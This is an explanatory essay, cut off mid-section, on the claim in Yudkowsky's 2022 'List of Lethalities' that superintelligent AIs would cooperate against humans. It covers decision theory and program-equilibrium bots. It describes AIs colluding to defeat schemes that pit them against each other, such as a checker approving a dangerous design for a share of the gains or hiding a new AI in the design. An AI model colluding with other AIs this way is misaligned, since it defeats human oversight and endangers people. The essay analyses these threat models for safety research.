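# Would superintelligences cooperate against humans? The decision-theory claim in the 2022 "List of Lethalities"

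## What the 2022 list claims about AIs cooperating

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. It gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. Most of the list concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intended, or at least not to harm them. Items 34 and 35 address the hope that, even if nobody can make a single powerful AI trustworthy, people could build several and set them against each other, so that one inspects another's work or several keep each other in check. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs would make a deal with each other that excludes humans.

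The answer draws on decision theory, the study of which option a rational agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. Yudkowsky favours logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other agents' predictions of it. These ideas appear in the 2022 list only here, as a premise.

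### The two items

Yudkowsky put both items under the heading "Miscellaneous unworkable schemes", after nine items on why the world cannot avoid the problem and 24 on why alignment is hard. The only other item under that heading, item 36, is about keeping an AI sealed off from the world. By this point in the list, he assumes the available AIs are misaligned. In his example for item 35, one AI secretly wants only paperclips and another secretly wants only staples.

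In item 34, Yudkowsky writes that coordination schemes between superintelligences "are not things that humans can participate in", because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He then imagines a "multipolar" world (one with many powerful AIs, none of them dominant) that contains humanity and 20 superintelligences with different utility functions. He writes that this world has a "natural and obvious equilibrium" in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

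A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky complains in item 2 that most people picture something that "went to double college", when he means useful cognitive power. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. An AI that cares only for paperclips might score a future by the number of paperclips in it. These scores also let it compare gambles, so it would value an even chance of ten paperclips or none the same as five for certain. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Yudkowsky is therefore predicting that 20 AIs that want different things will settle into a pattern that excludes humanity and that none of them has a reason to leave.

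In item 35 he writes that schemes for playing such AIs off against each other stop working once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, or about "probability distributions over" that code. An AI would therefore not need a full copy of the other's program, only well-founded beliefs about it. He then makes the general claim that any system of "sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". In his example, one AI, the proposer, designs a nanotechnological system, and people ask a second AI, the checker, whether the design is safe.

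A reader can accept either item 34 or item 35 without the other. Item 34 is a forecast about who ends up cooperating with whom, while item 35 is a stronger claim about what AIs are able to do. Twenty AIs might agree to shut humanity out and still quarrel over everything else, as wartime allies do. An outsider could exploit those quarrels, but not if the AIs behaved as a single agent. A checker might also approve a bad design for a share of the proceeds, even if larger groups of AIs never manage to agree on anything. This would be collusion, meaning cooperation between AIs that defeats the purpose for which people set them to check or compete with one another. The practical half of item 35 therefore requires much less than the general claim, because collusion has to succeed only on the occasion that counts.

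In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave separate views on item 34, labeled "Multipolar collusion", and item 35, labeled "Multi-agent is single-agent". Their list of the most controversial points included item 35 but not item 34. One respondent agreed with item 35 and found it hard to imagine highly intelligent AIs playing any game that people intend. Another called it unclear, and would disagree if Yudkowsky meant it to cover debate, a training method in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge and the winner gets a reward. Only one respondent commented on item 34, and was not convinced that it adds any unusual difficulty to the existing problem of making the AI on people's own side accept correction.

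These ratings are at best a rough guide, because some of the DeepMind respondents worked from one-sentence summaries. The summary of item 34 kept the opening statement about humans but left out the equilibrium, which is the part that contains a prediction.

### Five steps

Behind both items lies a single chain of reasoning. Yudkowsky does not number its steps, but it has five:

1. **The AIs gain by cooperating.** Each does better, by its own utility function, under some joint deal than under rivalry.
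2. **Each can verify the other's conditional commitment.** A conditional commitment is a binding policy of the form "I cooperate if you do", which works only if the other side can check it.
3. **They settle on a division.** Many deals would beat rivalry, and the AIs have to agree on one.
4. **Humans cannot join.** People cannot check what a superintelligence has committed itself to, so they cannot make their own conduct depend on it.
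5. **Schemes that rely on rivalry between AIs fail.** The AIs that people set to compete or to inspect one another serve the joint deal instead.

Yudkowsky supports some of these steps much better than others. He takes the gains from cooperation for granted, which is often reasonable. Suppose the paperclip maximizer and the staples maximizer expect a war that each has a 40% chance of winning, with a 20% chance of ruin for both. If each values resources in proportion to how much it gets, fighting is worth 0.4 of a universe to either side and an even split is worth 0.5. But two AIs would gain nothing by cooperating in a contest where whatever one wins, the other loses.

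Yudkowsky writes mostly about verification and says little about how the AIs would divide the gains. In the example of the proposer and the checker, the bargain depends on whether the checker can verify what the proposer has committed to and act accordingly. He has the two AIs split the gains equally, but leaves open what 20 AIs of unequal strength would do.

Yudkowsky excludes humans because they could not check the AIs' commitments by reading their code. Retellings tend to omit this reason. A plain-language *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, for example, describes the AIs as shutting humanity out "if humanity is the least intelligent member of the group". On Yudkowsky's reasoning, a fairly limited program might be able to take part if it could check the others' commitments, while a brilliant person who could not check them would be excluded.

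Any flaw in the premises also weakens the conclusion about rivalry, which applies only to AIs past a certain threshold. Yudkowsky says that the schemes stop working if the AIs "advance to the point of" coordinating through each other's code. Item 35 gives no reason to think that people cannot play less advanced AIs against one another. Yudkowsky does not say where the point lies, or how anyone would know that an AI had passed it.

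### How firmly Yudkowsky puts the claim

Neither item contains or cites a proof or formal model, and the wording is softer than the tone of the list might suggest. "List of Lethalities" says that agents can "probably" behave as one and calls the equilibrium "natural and obvious". That is a weaker claim than calling it the only equilibrium, since a game can have several, and calling one of them natural is a judgement about where the players will end up.

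In his preamble, Yudkowsky also says he is not claiming that anything is impossible in principle, only that people are not on course to solve these problems in time, on the first attempt that matters. A scheme for balancing AIs against each other is therefore a counterexample to item 35 if it would work the first time, but not if it would need a century of trial and error. In item 41 he grants that some of his analysis is bound to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction".

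Such hedges may make the claim more careful, or only harder to test. *Reevaluating "AGI Ruin" in 2026*, an April 2026 reappraisal on the forum LessWrong, marks item 34 with a tick, meaning agreement with little to add. Its general criticism of the list, though, is that arguments that sound concrete depend mostly on underspecified phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". This criticism fits item 35 well, because if two AIs fail to collude, a defender can always reply that they were not "sufficiently intelligent".

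Yudkowsky also gives a version of the scenario that doesn't depend on his decision theory. For readers who prefer "simplified catastrophes without any logical decision theory", he describes a proposer that hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. A superhuman checker can see from that code that the new AI will divide the universe between proposer and checker. Neither has to rely on the other's promise, because the new AI carries out the division. Refuting logical decision theory would therefore not be enough to refute item 35. This version still requires a checker that can read what people cannot and a division that both AIs accept.

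### The result the claim has to overturn

Game theorists do not expect self-interested agents to cooperate merely because all of them would benefit. Their standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The story about prisoners, which Albert Tucker added, has two suspects in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or confess, which counts as defecting. With the conventional payoffs, where a higher number is better, the game looks like this (Row's payoff comes first in each cell):

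| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row should therefore defect either way, and the same reasoning applies to Column. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

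Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player that switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

Intelligence alone doesn't help the players avoid the bad outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs, so cleverer players would just reach that outcome sooner. Expecting the other player to cooperate doesn't help either. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability *q*, Row's expected payoff is 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 1, from defecting. Defecting is better by *q* + 1, which is at least one point for any *q*.

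The familiar way to get players to cooperate is to have them play many rounds, so that each can punish a defection in a later round. This would help the AIs in item 35 little, because the checker approves the design only once, and the proposer may never need the checker again if the plot succeeds.

With 20 superintelligences and humanity there are 21 players, and humanity can gain more than any AI by staying out of the AIs' cooperation. This can happen in the public goods game, a common many-player relative of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either keeps an endowment or puts it into a pot, which the organiser multiplies and shares equally among all players, including those who kept theirs. Suppose each player starts with 1 unit and the organiser triples the pot. A player who contributes gets back only a seventh of a unit from that contribution, so on the standard analysis everyone keeps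 their unit, although all would have ended with 3 if all had contributed. If the 20 AIs contribute anyway and humanity does not, each AI ends with about 2.86 units and humanity with about 3.86.

Item 34 therefore holds only if the AIs can keep the benefits of their cooperation among themselves. They could do this through conditional commitments, with each AI cooperating only with those whose matching commitment it had verified.

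They would also weaken the argument for defecting. The calculation with *q* uses the same probability whichever move Row makes. That is right for suspects in separate cells, since neither can respond to the other's choice, but it may be wrong for two programs that can read each other. If Column's program cooperates only when it finds that Row's program will cooperate too, Row cannot switch to defecting without Column defecting as well. This rules out the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, leaving a choice between payoffs of 3 and 1.

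## Logical decision theory, from research problem to premise

Two players' moves can also be correlated when neither can read the other. Suppose an AI plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, which runs on a separate machine, has the same information and cannot communicate with it. Whatever the AI decides, the copy decides too, so both get 3 or both get 1. Decision theorists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether this gives the AI a reason to cooperate.

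### The dilemma against an exact copy

Most specialists favour causal decision theory, under which an agent picks the act with the best effects. The AI's move does not affect the copy's, so the AI assigns the same probability *q* to the copy cooperating, whichever move it considers itself. Defecting then has the higher expected payoff, as it did for the suspects in separate cells. The AI defects, the copy defects for the same reason, and each gets 1.

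Under evidential decision theory, the traditional rival, an agent picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. If the AI learned that it had cooperated, it would know that the copy had too, and would expect 3. If it learned that it had defected, it would expect 1. It therefore cooperates.

Functional decision theory has the fullest academic presentation of the logical decision theories. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. The AI and the copy compute the same function, so the AI compares a world where both cooperate with a world where both defect.

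| Theory | What the agent varies in imagination | Cooperating | Defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Its own physical act | 3*q* | 4*q* + 1 | Defect |
| Evidential | The news about which act it chose | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Functional | The output of its decision function, wherever that function runs | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

Yudkowsky and Soares write the functional rule like this:

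FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E( *V* | do( FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a* ) )

*P* is the agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, *x* is what it has observed, *a* is an option, and *V* is the utility of the outcome. *G* is a map of what depends on what. The "do" operation sets one item on the map to a chosen value, recalculates whatever depends on it and leaves the rest alone. E is the expected value of the result, and argmax picks the option with the highest expected value. For each option, the agent imagines that its decision function outputs that option and works out what else would be different. It then takes the option with the best expected result.

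In the copy's case, the map has one arrow from the function's output to the AI's move and another to the copy's move. Setting the output to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, for a payoff of 3, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1. A causal agent uses almost the same formula but sets its own physical act, do(ACT = *a*), instead of the function's output. No arrow runs from that act to the copy's move, so *q* never changes.

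Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the AI and its copy subjunctive dependence. They compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the other's color. An evidential agent does not distinguish between these two kinds of correlation. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the usual reading of the theory, an evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes because the lesion does not compute anything about the agent's decision.

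Functional decision theory applies to predictors as well as copies. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take a closed box alone or take it with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would leave the open one, and nothing otherwise. A functional agent reasons as if the predictor held a copy of it. By that reasoning, taking the closed box alone is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so it takes only the closed box. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box. The extension to predictors makes the theory relevant to item 35, where the AIs have different goals and are not copies, but may have good models of each other.

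The closest match to item 35 is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a stranger dying in the desert and offers a ride in exchange for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a causal agent has nothing to gain by paying. It knows this in advance, so it cannot sincerely promise to pay, and it stays in the desert. An evidential agent has the same problem, but a functional agent pays. If survival is worth $1,000,000 and the driver is equally accurate about payers and non-payers, the expected value is $989,010 for a passenger who would pay and $10,000 for one who wouldn't.

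Yudkowsky's proposer is in the passenger's position because it already has its nanotechnology by the time it has to give the checker its share. A causal agent that had not bound itself in some way would keep everything, and a good enough checker would foresee this and refuse. A functional agent would hand over the share, which the checker could also foresee.

### A research problem

For about a decade, people in and around MIRI worked on these puzzles as open problems. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have committed itself to doing before it observed anything. Yudkowsky set out his own version, timeless decision theory, in 2010.

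Timeless decision theory soon had trouble with a case called counterfactual mugging, according to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In this case, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails, and pays $10,000 on heads only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. An updateless agent pays even after seeing tails, but a timeless agent refuses because it takes the result into account and can then only lose by paying.

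Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein connected decision theory to alignment in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They argued that neither causal nor evidential decision theory describes a procedure that a highly capable AI should approximate. They saw more promise in having agents choose whole policies instead of single acts, and in working out what would follow if a computation had a different output. MIRI's wider agent-foundations agenda also covered other basic questions about reasoning, such as how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant continued this work in *Embedded Agency* (2019), first published as a web series in 2018. They treated decision theory as one of several problems that arise because real agents, unlike textbook ones, are part of the world they reason about.

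None of this work produced a finished theory. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted in 2017 that nobody knew how to construct the map *G* from observation, and called this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the area. There are methods for discovering causes, but none for discovering what depends on the output of a computation. An agent can therefore use their formula only once somebody has supplied the map.

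The researchers also disagreed among themselves. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* quotes Soares recalling that Wei Dai had declined to co-author the 2017 paper, partly because he wanted to replace its causal-style maps with something closer to evidential reasoning. In the same conversation, Demski said that nearly everyone who had thought hard about the subject agreed that an agent should choose as if it controlled every agent that sufficiently resembles it. He described the rest as "live debates", including whether to be updateless at all. When Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how to measure "sufficiently resemble", Demski answered with the evidential test of how strongly the decisions correlate, adjusted by setting aside some of what the agent knows. He called that adjustment ad hoc.

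### Why MIRI worked on it

In *Comment on decision theory* (2018), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote that the unsolved puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination pointed to holes in people's understanding of good reasoning. He compared this to building a probabilistic reasoner without knowing probability theory. Trial and error might produce one, but its builders would have little idea in advance which designs would work or how they would fail. Speaking for the institute, he explicitly denied that it wanted to program the right decision theory into an AI. Elsewhere he added that, so far as MIRI was concerned, correct reasoning could arise in an AI by accident, provided the system ended up safe.

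Wei Dai remembered a more direct worry from the early years, that an AI that started with a flawed decision theory might give in to threats from distant agents, lose out to rivals that committed themselves first, or fail to cooperate with other AIs. He did the research to understand such failures and to make progress on related puzzles, including free will and anthropic reasoning (how to reason from the fact of one's own existence). He did not expect people to settle decision theory so well that an AI would not need to find and repair flaws in its own.

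These accounts are compatible, since a field can have several motives, but they differ on the consequences of failure. In Bensinger's account, a gap in the theory leaves engineers confused, while in the worry Wei Dai recalled, such a gap could lose humanity the future. Both assume that people would be designing an AI on their own side, so an inability to cooperate with other AIs would be a defect. Items 34 and 35 instead concern misaligned AIs, whose ability to cooperate is the danger.

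### What changed by 2022

Yudkowsky does not call decision theory an unsolved problem in any item of the 2022 list. The 24 items on the difficulty of alignment deal with training, goals, correction and the opacity of neural networks. In item 23, he writes that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, but he reports no similar failure with counterfactuals or updatelessness. The phrase "logical decision theory" occurs only in item 35, where he treats superintelligences as able to use it and humans as unable to.

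Yudkowsky does not explain the omission there. He had partly explained it in a 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, who thought that an aligned superintelligence using causal decision theory would almost certainly be good enough. Yudkowsky answered that the first powerful AI should do only a limited task, just enough to stop other people from building a dangerous one, and that a causal agent could plausibly manage this if its makers restricted what it thought about. He still wanted the makers to understand logical decision theory so that they would know which restrictions to impose. He thought the theory mattered more for an AI with open-ended responsibility for human values, which he advised against attempting first. He keeps this order in the list, where he calls for a single large, decisive task (item 6) and dismisses the open-ended project as out of reach on a first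 try (item 24).

Anything beyond that is inference. The silence is not a sign that MIRI had solved the problem, since Demski was describing live debates only a year earlier. More likely, other obstacles had come to seem more pressing. Yudkowsky argues in item 17 that nobody knows how to put particular inner properties into a system trained by current methods, and a perfect decision theory would not much help engineers who could not install it. He may also have thought that superintelligences would work the theory out for themselves. Item 35 makes most sense on that assumption, but he does not defend it there.

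A person can be sure that a superintelligence will do something without being able to specify how, just as people expected computers to beat them at chess before anyone could program a strong player. So it is consistent to say that humans haven't finished a theory and that it will be available to superintelligences. But an unfinished theory gives much weaker support to a specific forecast, because nobody can derive the forecast from it.

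### What philosophers have objected to

The theory has had few supporters among academic philosophers. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected it. He published a version of his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. But a related paper, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field, so the idea is worth academic attention.

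The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some of functional decision theory's recommendations "insane". Suppose a blackmailer will ruin someone unless they pay one dollar, and the victim will never face such a threat again. An agent that follows the theory refuses to pay, because blackmailers tend to leave alone the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid the threat.

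He is also unconvinced that functional agents end up richer, because that depends on what one counts. They may receive fewer threats over a lifetime, but among people facing a threat, the causal agents who pay do better. He gives the example of a man who will be miserable if he has children, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against children, the man would probably not exist. Because he values existing, as a functional agent he has children and is miserable.

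A commenter, artifax, objected that some of these situations cannot arise. Artifax argued that a perfect predictor would never blackmail a functional agent, so it doesn't matter how such an agent fares under blackmail, and that if the predictor is slightly unreliable, situations where functional agents lose are rarer than situations where they gain. Schwarz replied that he had meant unreliable predictors. He granted that purely selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this was the right test. He thought a theory should give good results in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it, and conceded that he could not prove this to someone who disagreed.

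The philosopher William MacAskill made the same complaint with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right box. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left box, even though it can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates the basic principle that an agent certain of the result of each option should choose the option with the best result.

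Defenders would assess the whole policy, as Yudkowsky and Soares do for a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent with a policy of going left almost never finds a bomb there and saves $100 almost every time. On MacAskill's figures, the policy is worthwhile unless the agent values avoiding death at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. That is a good argument for adopting the policy beforehand, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the question is what to do now, with the bomb in plain sight. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse, with each side holding to its intuitions.

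Other objections concern whether the theory has definite content. A functional agent has to imagine its decision function giving an output that it does not give. If the function actually outputs "cooperate", then "it outputs defect" is a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so an agent that reasoned this way could conclude whatever it liked. He also doubts that the agent's beliefs would still obey the rules of probability after such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their paper that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that a functional agent needs to answer only the narrow question of how predictions of its action would change if its output did. Their reply shows that people have workable habits for such cases, but it doesn't supply a rule for reasoning from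 a false supposition.

MacAskill asks which systems count as running the agent's function. A predictor might guess a person's choice from the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. This predictor runs nothing like the person's reasoning, so a functional agent should presumably treat the link as a correlation and act like a causal agent. MacAskill thinks most predictors would be of this kind. He also imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever a familiar one shows none, and the reverse. The two calculators do the same sum if the sign means the opposite in that country, and different sums if it doesn't. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm until somebody decides how to interpret their outputs. Demski suggested to him that one could accept the point about Scots and take both boxes in that case, but MacAskill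 thinks this gives up much of the theory's original appeal.

### How much of this the claim needs

Objections to what functional decision theory recommends barely weaken Yudkowsky's forecast in items 34 and 35, because the forecast does not depend on whether the theory is the correct account of rationality. Schwarz may be right that refusing the blackmailer is insane, but superintelligences that were insane in this way would still cooperate with each other, and humanity would still be outside the deal.

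The objections about content matter more. In the formula, an agent sets the output of its function given its own beliefs, map and observations. An exact copy shares all of these inputs, but a paperclip maximizer and a staples maximizer do not, even if both follow functional decision theory perfectly, and they also disagree about *V*. Whether one AI's decision then carries over to the other depends on the map, which nobody knows how to construct. The dilemma against an exact copy is therefore a poor guide to 20 superintelligences with different utility functions. They may well model each other closely enough for their decisions to depend on each other in the required way, but that needs a separate argument.

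It is also uncertain whether superintelligences would adopt the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a causal agent that could rewrite itself would stop using causal decision theory in future dilemmas, but would keep using it in any that had already begun. Yudkowsky said in the 2018 exchange that such an agent would become something odder, which he called "Son-of-CDT", rather than a logical agent. He expected logical agents to exploit it, for instance by refusing to accept less than $9.99 when dividing $10 with it. So even he does not think that every capable agent ends up with the same decision theory. Some alignment researchers suspect that intelligence alone does not make agents agree on a decision theory, just as it does not make them agree on values.

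The difference may not matter much for the central step of item 35. Suppose a causal AI is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against an AI that has made a conditional commitment and will read the causal AI's program first. Rewriting that program now will change what the other AI reads, and a causal agent takes such effects into account, so it writes in a matching commitment. This works only if it rewrites the program before the other AI reads it. If the opponent is instead an exact copy already running in a sealed room, the AI cannot influence it this way, and a causal agent defects.

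Schwarz would get cooperation another way, by building a causal agent that cares what happens to others. If each player in the dilemma counts the other's payoff as heavily as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other does. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care about staples, but it might make itself care about them if another AI would check for this and respond.

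*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes that the whole body of work is better understood as a study of commitments and was never a rival to causal decision theory. Whether or not that is right as intellectual history, it fits items 34 and 35. The AIs there need a way to bind themselves, or a disposition that works as well as binding, and each needs to be able to check the other's. Logical decision theory makes the binding easier, since a functional agent keeps a bargain without having arranged anything in advance, but it doesn't help with the checking. If the checker's decision does not depend at all on what the proposer will later do, a functional agent in the proposer's position has no link between the two in its model, and it keeps the whole universe just as a causal agent would.

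## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have a simple model of agents that can check each other's commitments. Two players each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives the full text of the other and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". They play only once, and the payoffs are the same as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

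A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Since switching programs also changes what the other program reads, even an agent that follows causal decision theory can have a reason to submit a program that cooperates.

### Matching an exact copy

The simplest program that achieves cooperation compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to work by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium".

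CliqueBot compares the other program's text with its own, which it reproduces by a standard programming trick called quining. It never runs the other program. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

Tennenholtz also proved a more general theorem, which *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) summarises. Players may choose their moves at random, with any probabilities. Any average payoffs they can reach this way are also the payoffs of some program equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, which a player can guarantee by defecting.

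The theorem covers unequal deals as well as fair ones. Suppose both players submit the same program, which has Row always cooperate and Column cooperate half the time if the two texts match. Row then averages 1.5 and Column averages 4. Row would prefer an even split, but if it submits a different program, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that many deals can hold once the players reach them, but not which one they will reach.

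Exact matching is also fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy of CliqueBot, the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. The same happens if one player writes the program in Python and the other in C++. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, but would have to decide in advance which programs to include. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". The 20 superintelligences in item 34 have different utility functions and perhaps different makers, so their code would be unlikely to match by accident, and they would first have to agree on a text to submit.

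### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that bases its choice on what its opponent does rather than on how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can express facts about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers.

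FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. So long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit it by defecting and getting 5 while FairBot gets 0.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is harder to see than the earlier results. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either got it wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

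The proof depends on Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose the axioms prove, for some statement S, that *if S has a proof, then S is true*. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove S itself. So a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements it can already prove, which is surprising because one might expect a trustworthy system to prove this for every statement. For example, a system that proved "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, which is Gödel's result that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

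For FairBot, let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic can prove each of these steps:

1. If A has a proof, then B is true, and if B has a proof, then A is true. This follows directly from the code, since each FairBot cooperates when it can prove that the other does.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, then A and B are both true.
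3. If the combined statement "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and B has a proof.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore true.

Since Peano arithmetic proves A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates. No step requires assuming that either program will cooperate.

The same argument doesn't show that the two FairBots defect. It would first need a proof that if the other FairBot provably defects, this one defects too. But FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof that the other program cooperates. A proof that the other program defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The argument works only for cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default.

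The endless regress ("I know that you know that I know...") also disappears. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain why with the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, the agents will cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. Then the agents can verify that it does, and combine that fact with the sentence to prove that they will cooperate. Finding this second proof makes them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, the agents cooperate, which is what the sentence states. This reasoning therefore proves the sentence, so the agents do cooperate.

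FairBot is much less fragile than CliqueBot. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs from different axioms. The proof that they cooperate doesn't depend on what either side values, so a paperclip maximizer and a staples maximizer could each submit a FairBot and each get 3. This makes FairBot a much better model of AIs with different utility functions than an exact copy.

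### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a mistake. They compare it to a person with a cold who infects friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. The virus may have "cooperated" by not mutating, but it wasn't responding to anything the person might do.

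Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot exploits it, but PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

PrudentBot has to look for the second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

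With the payoffs used here, the program in each row gets:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column of this table, but no program is best against every possible opponent. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all the others. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does well against it and PrudentBot does badly. They think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, which is reasonable, but because they are possible, a superintelligence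 couldn't find the right program by logic alone and would also need some idea of which programs it was likely to meet.

### Proofs of limited length

The FairBot in the original proof can't run on a real computer, because it searches through proofs of every length and never stops if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues expected versions with a limited search to behave the same way, and Critch proved this for FairBot.

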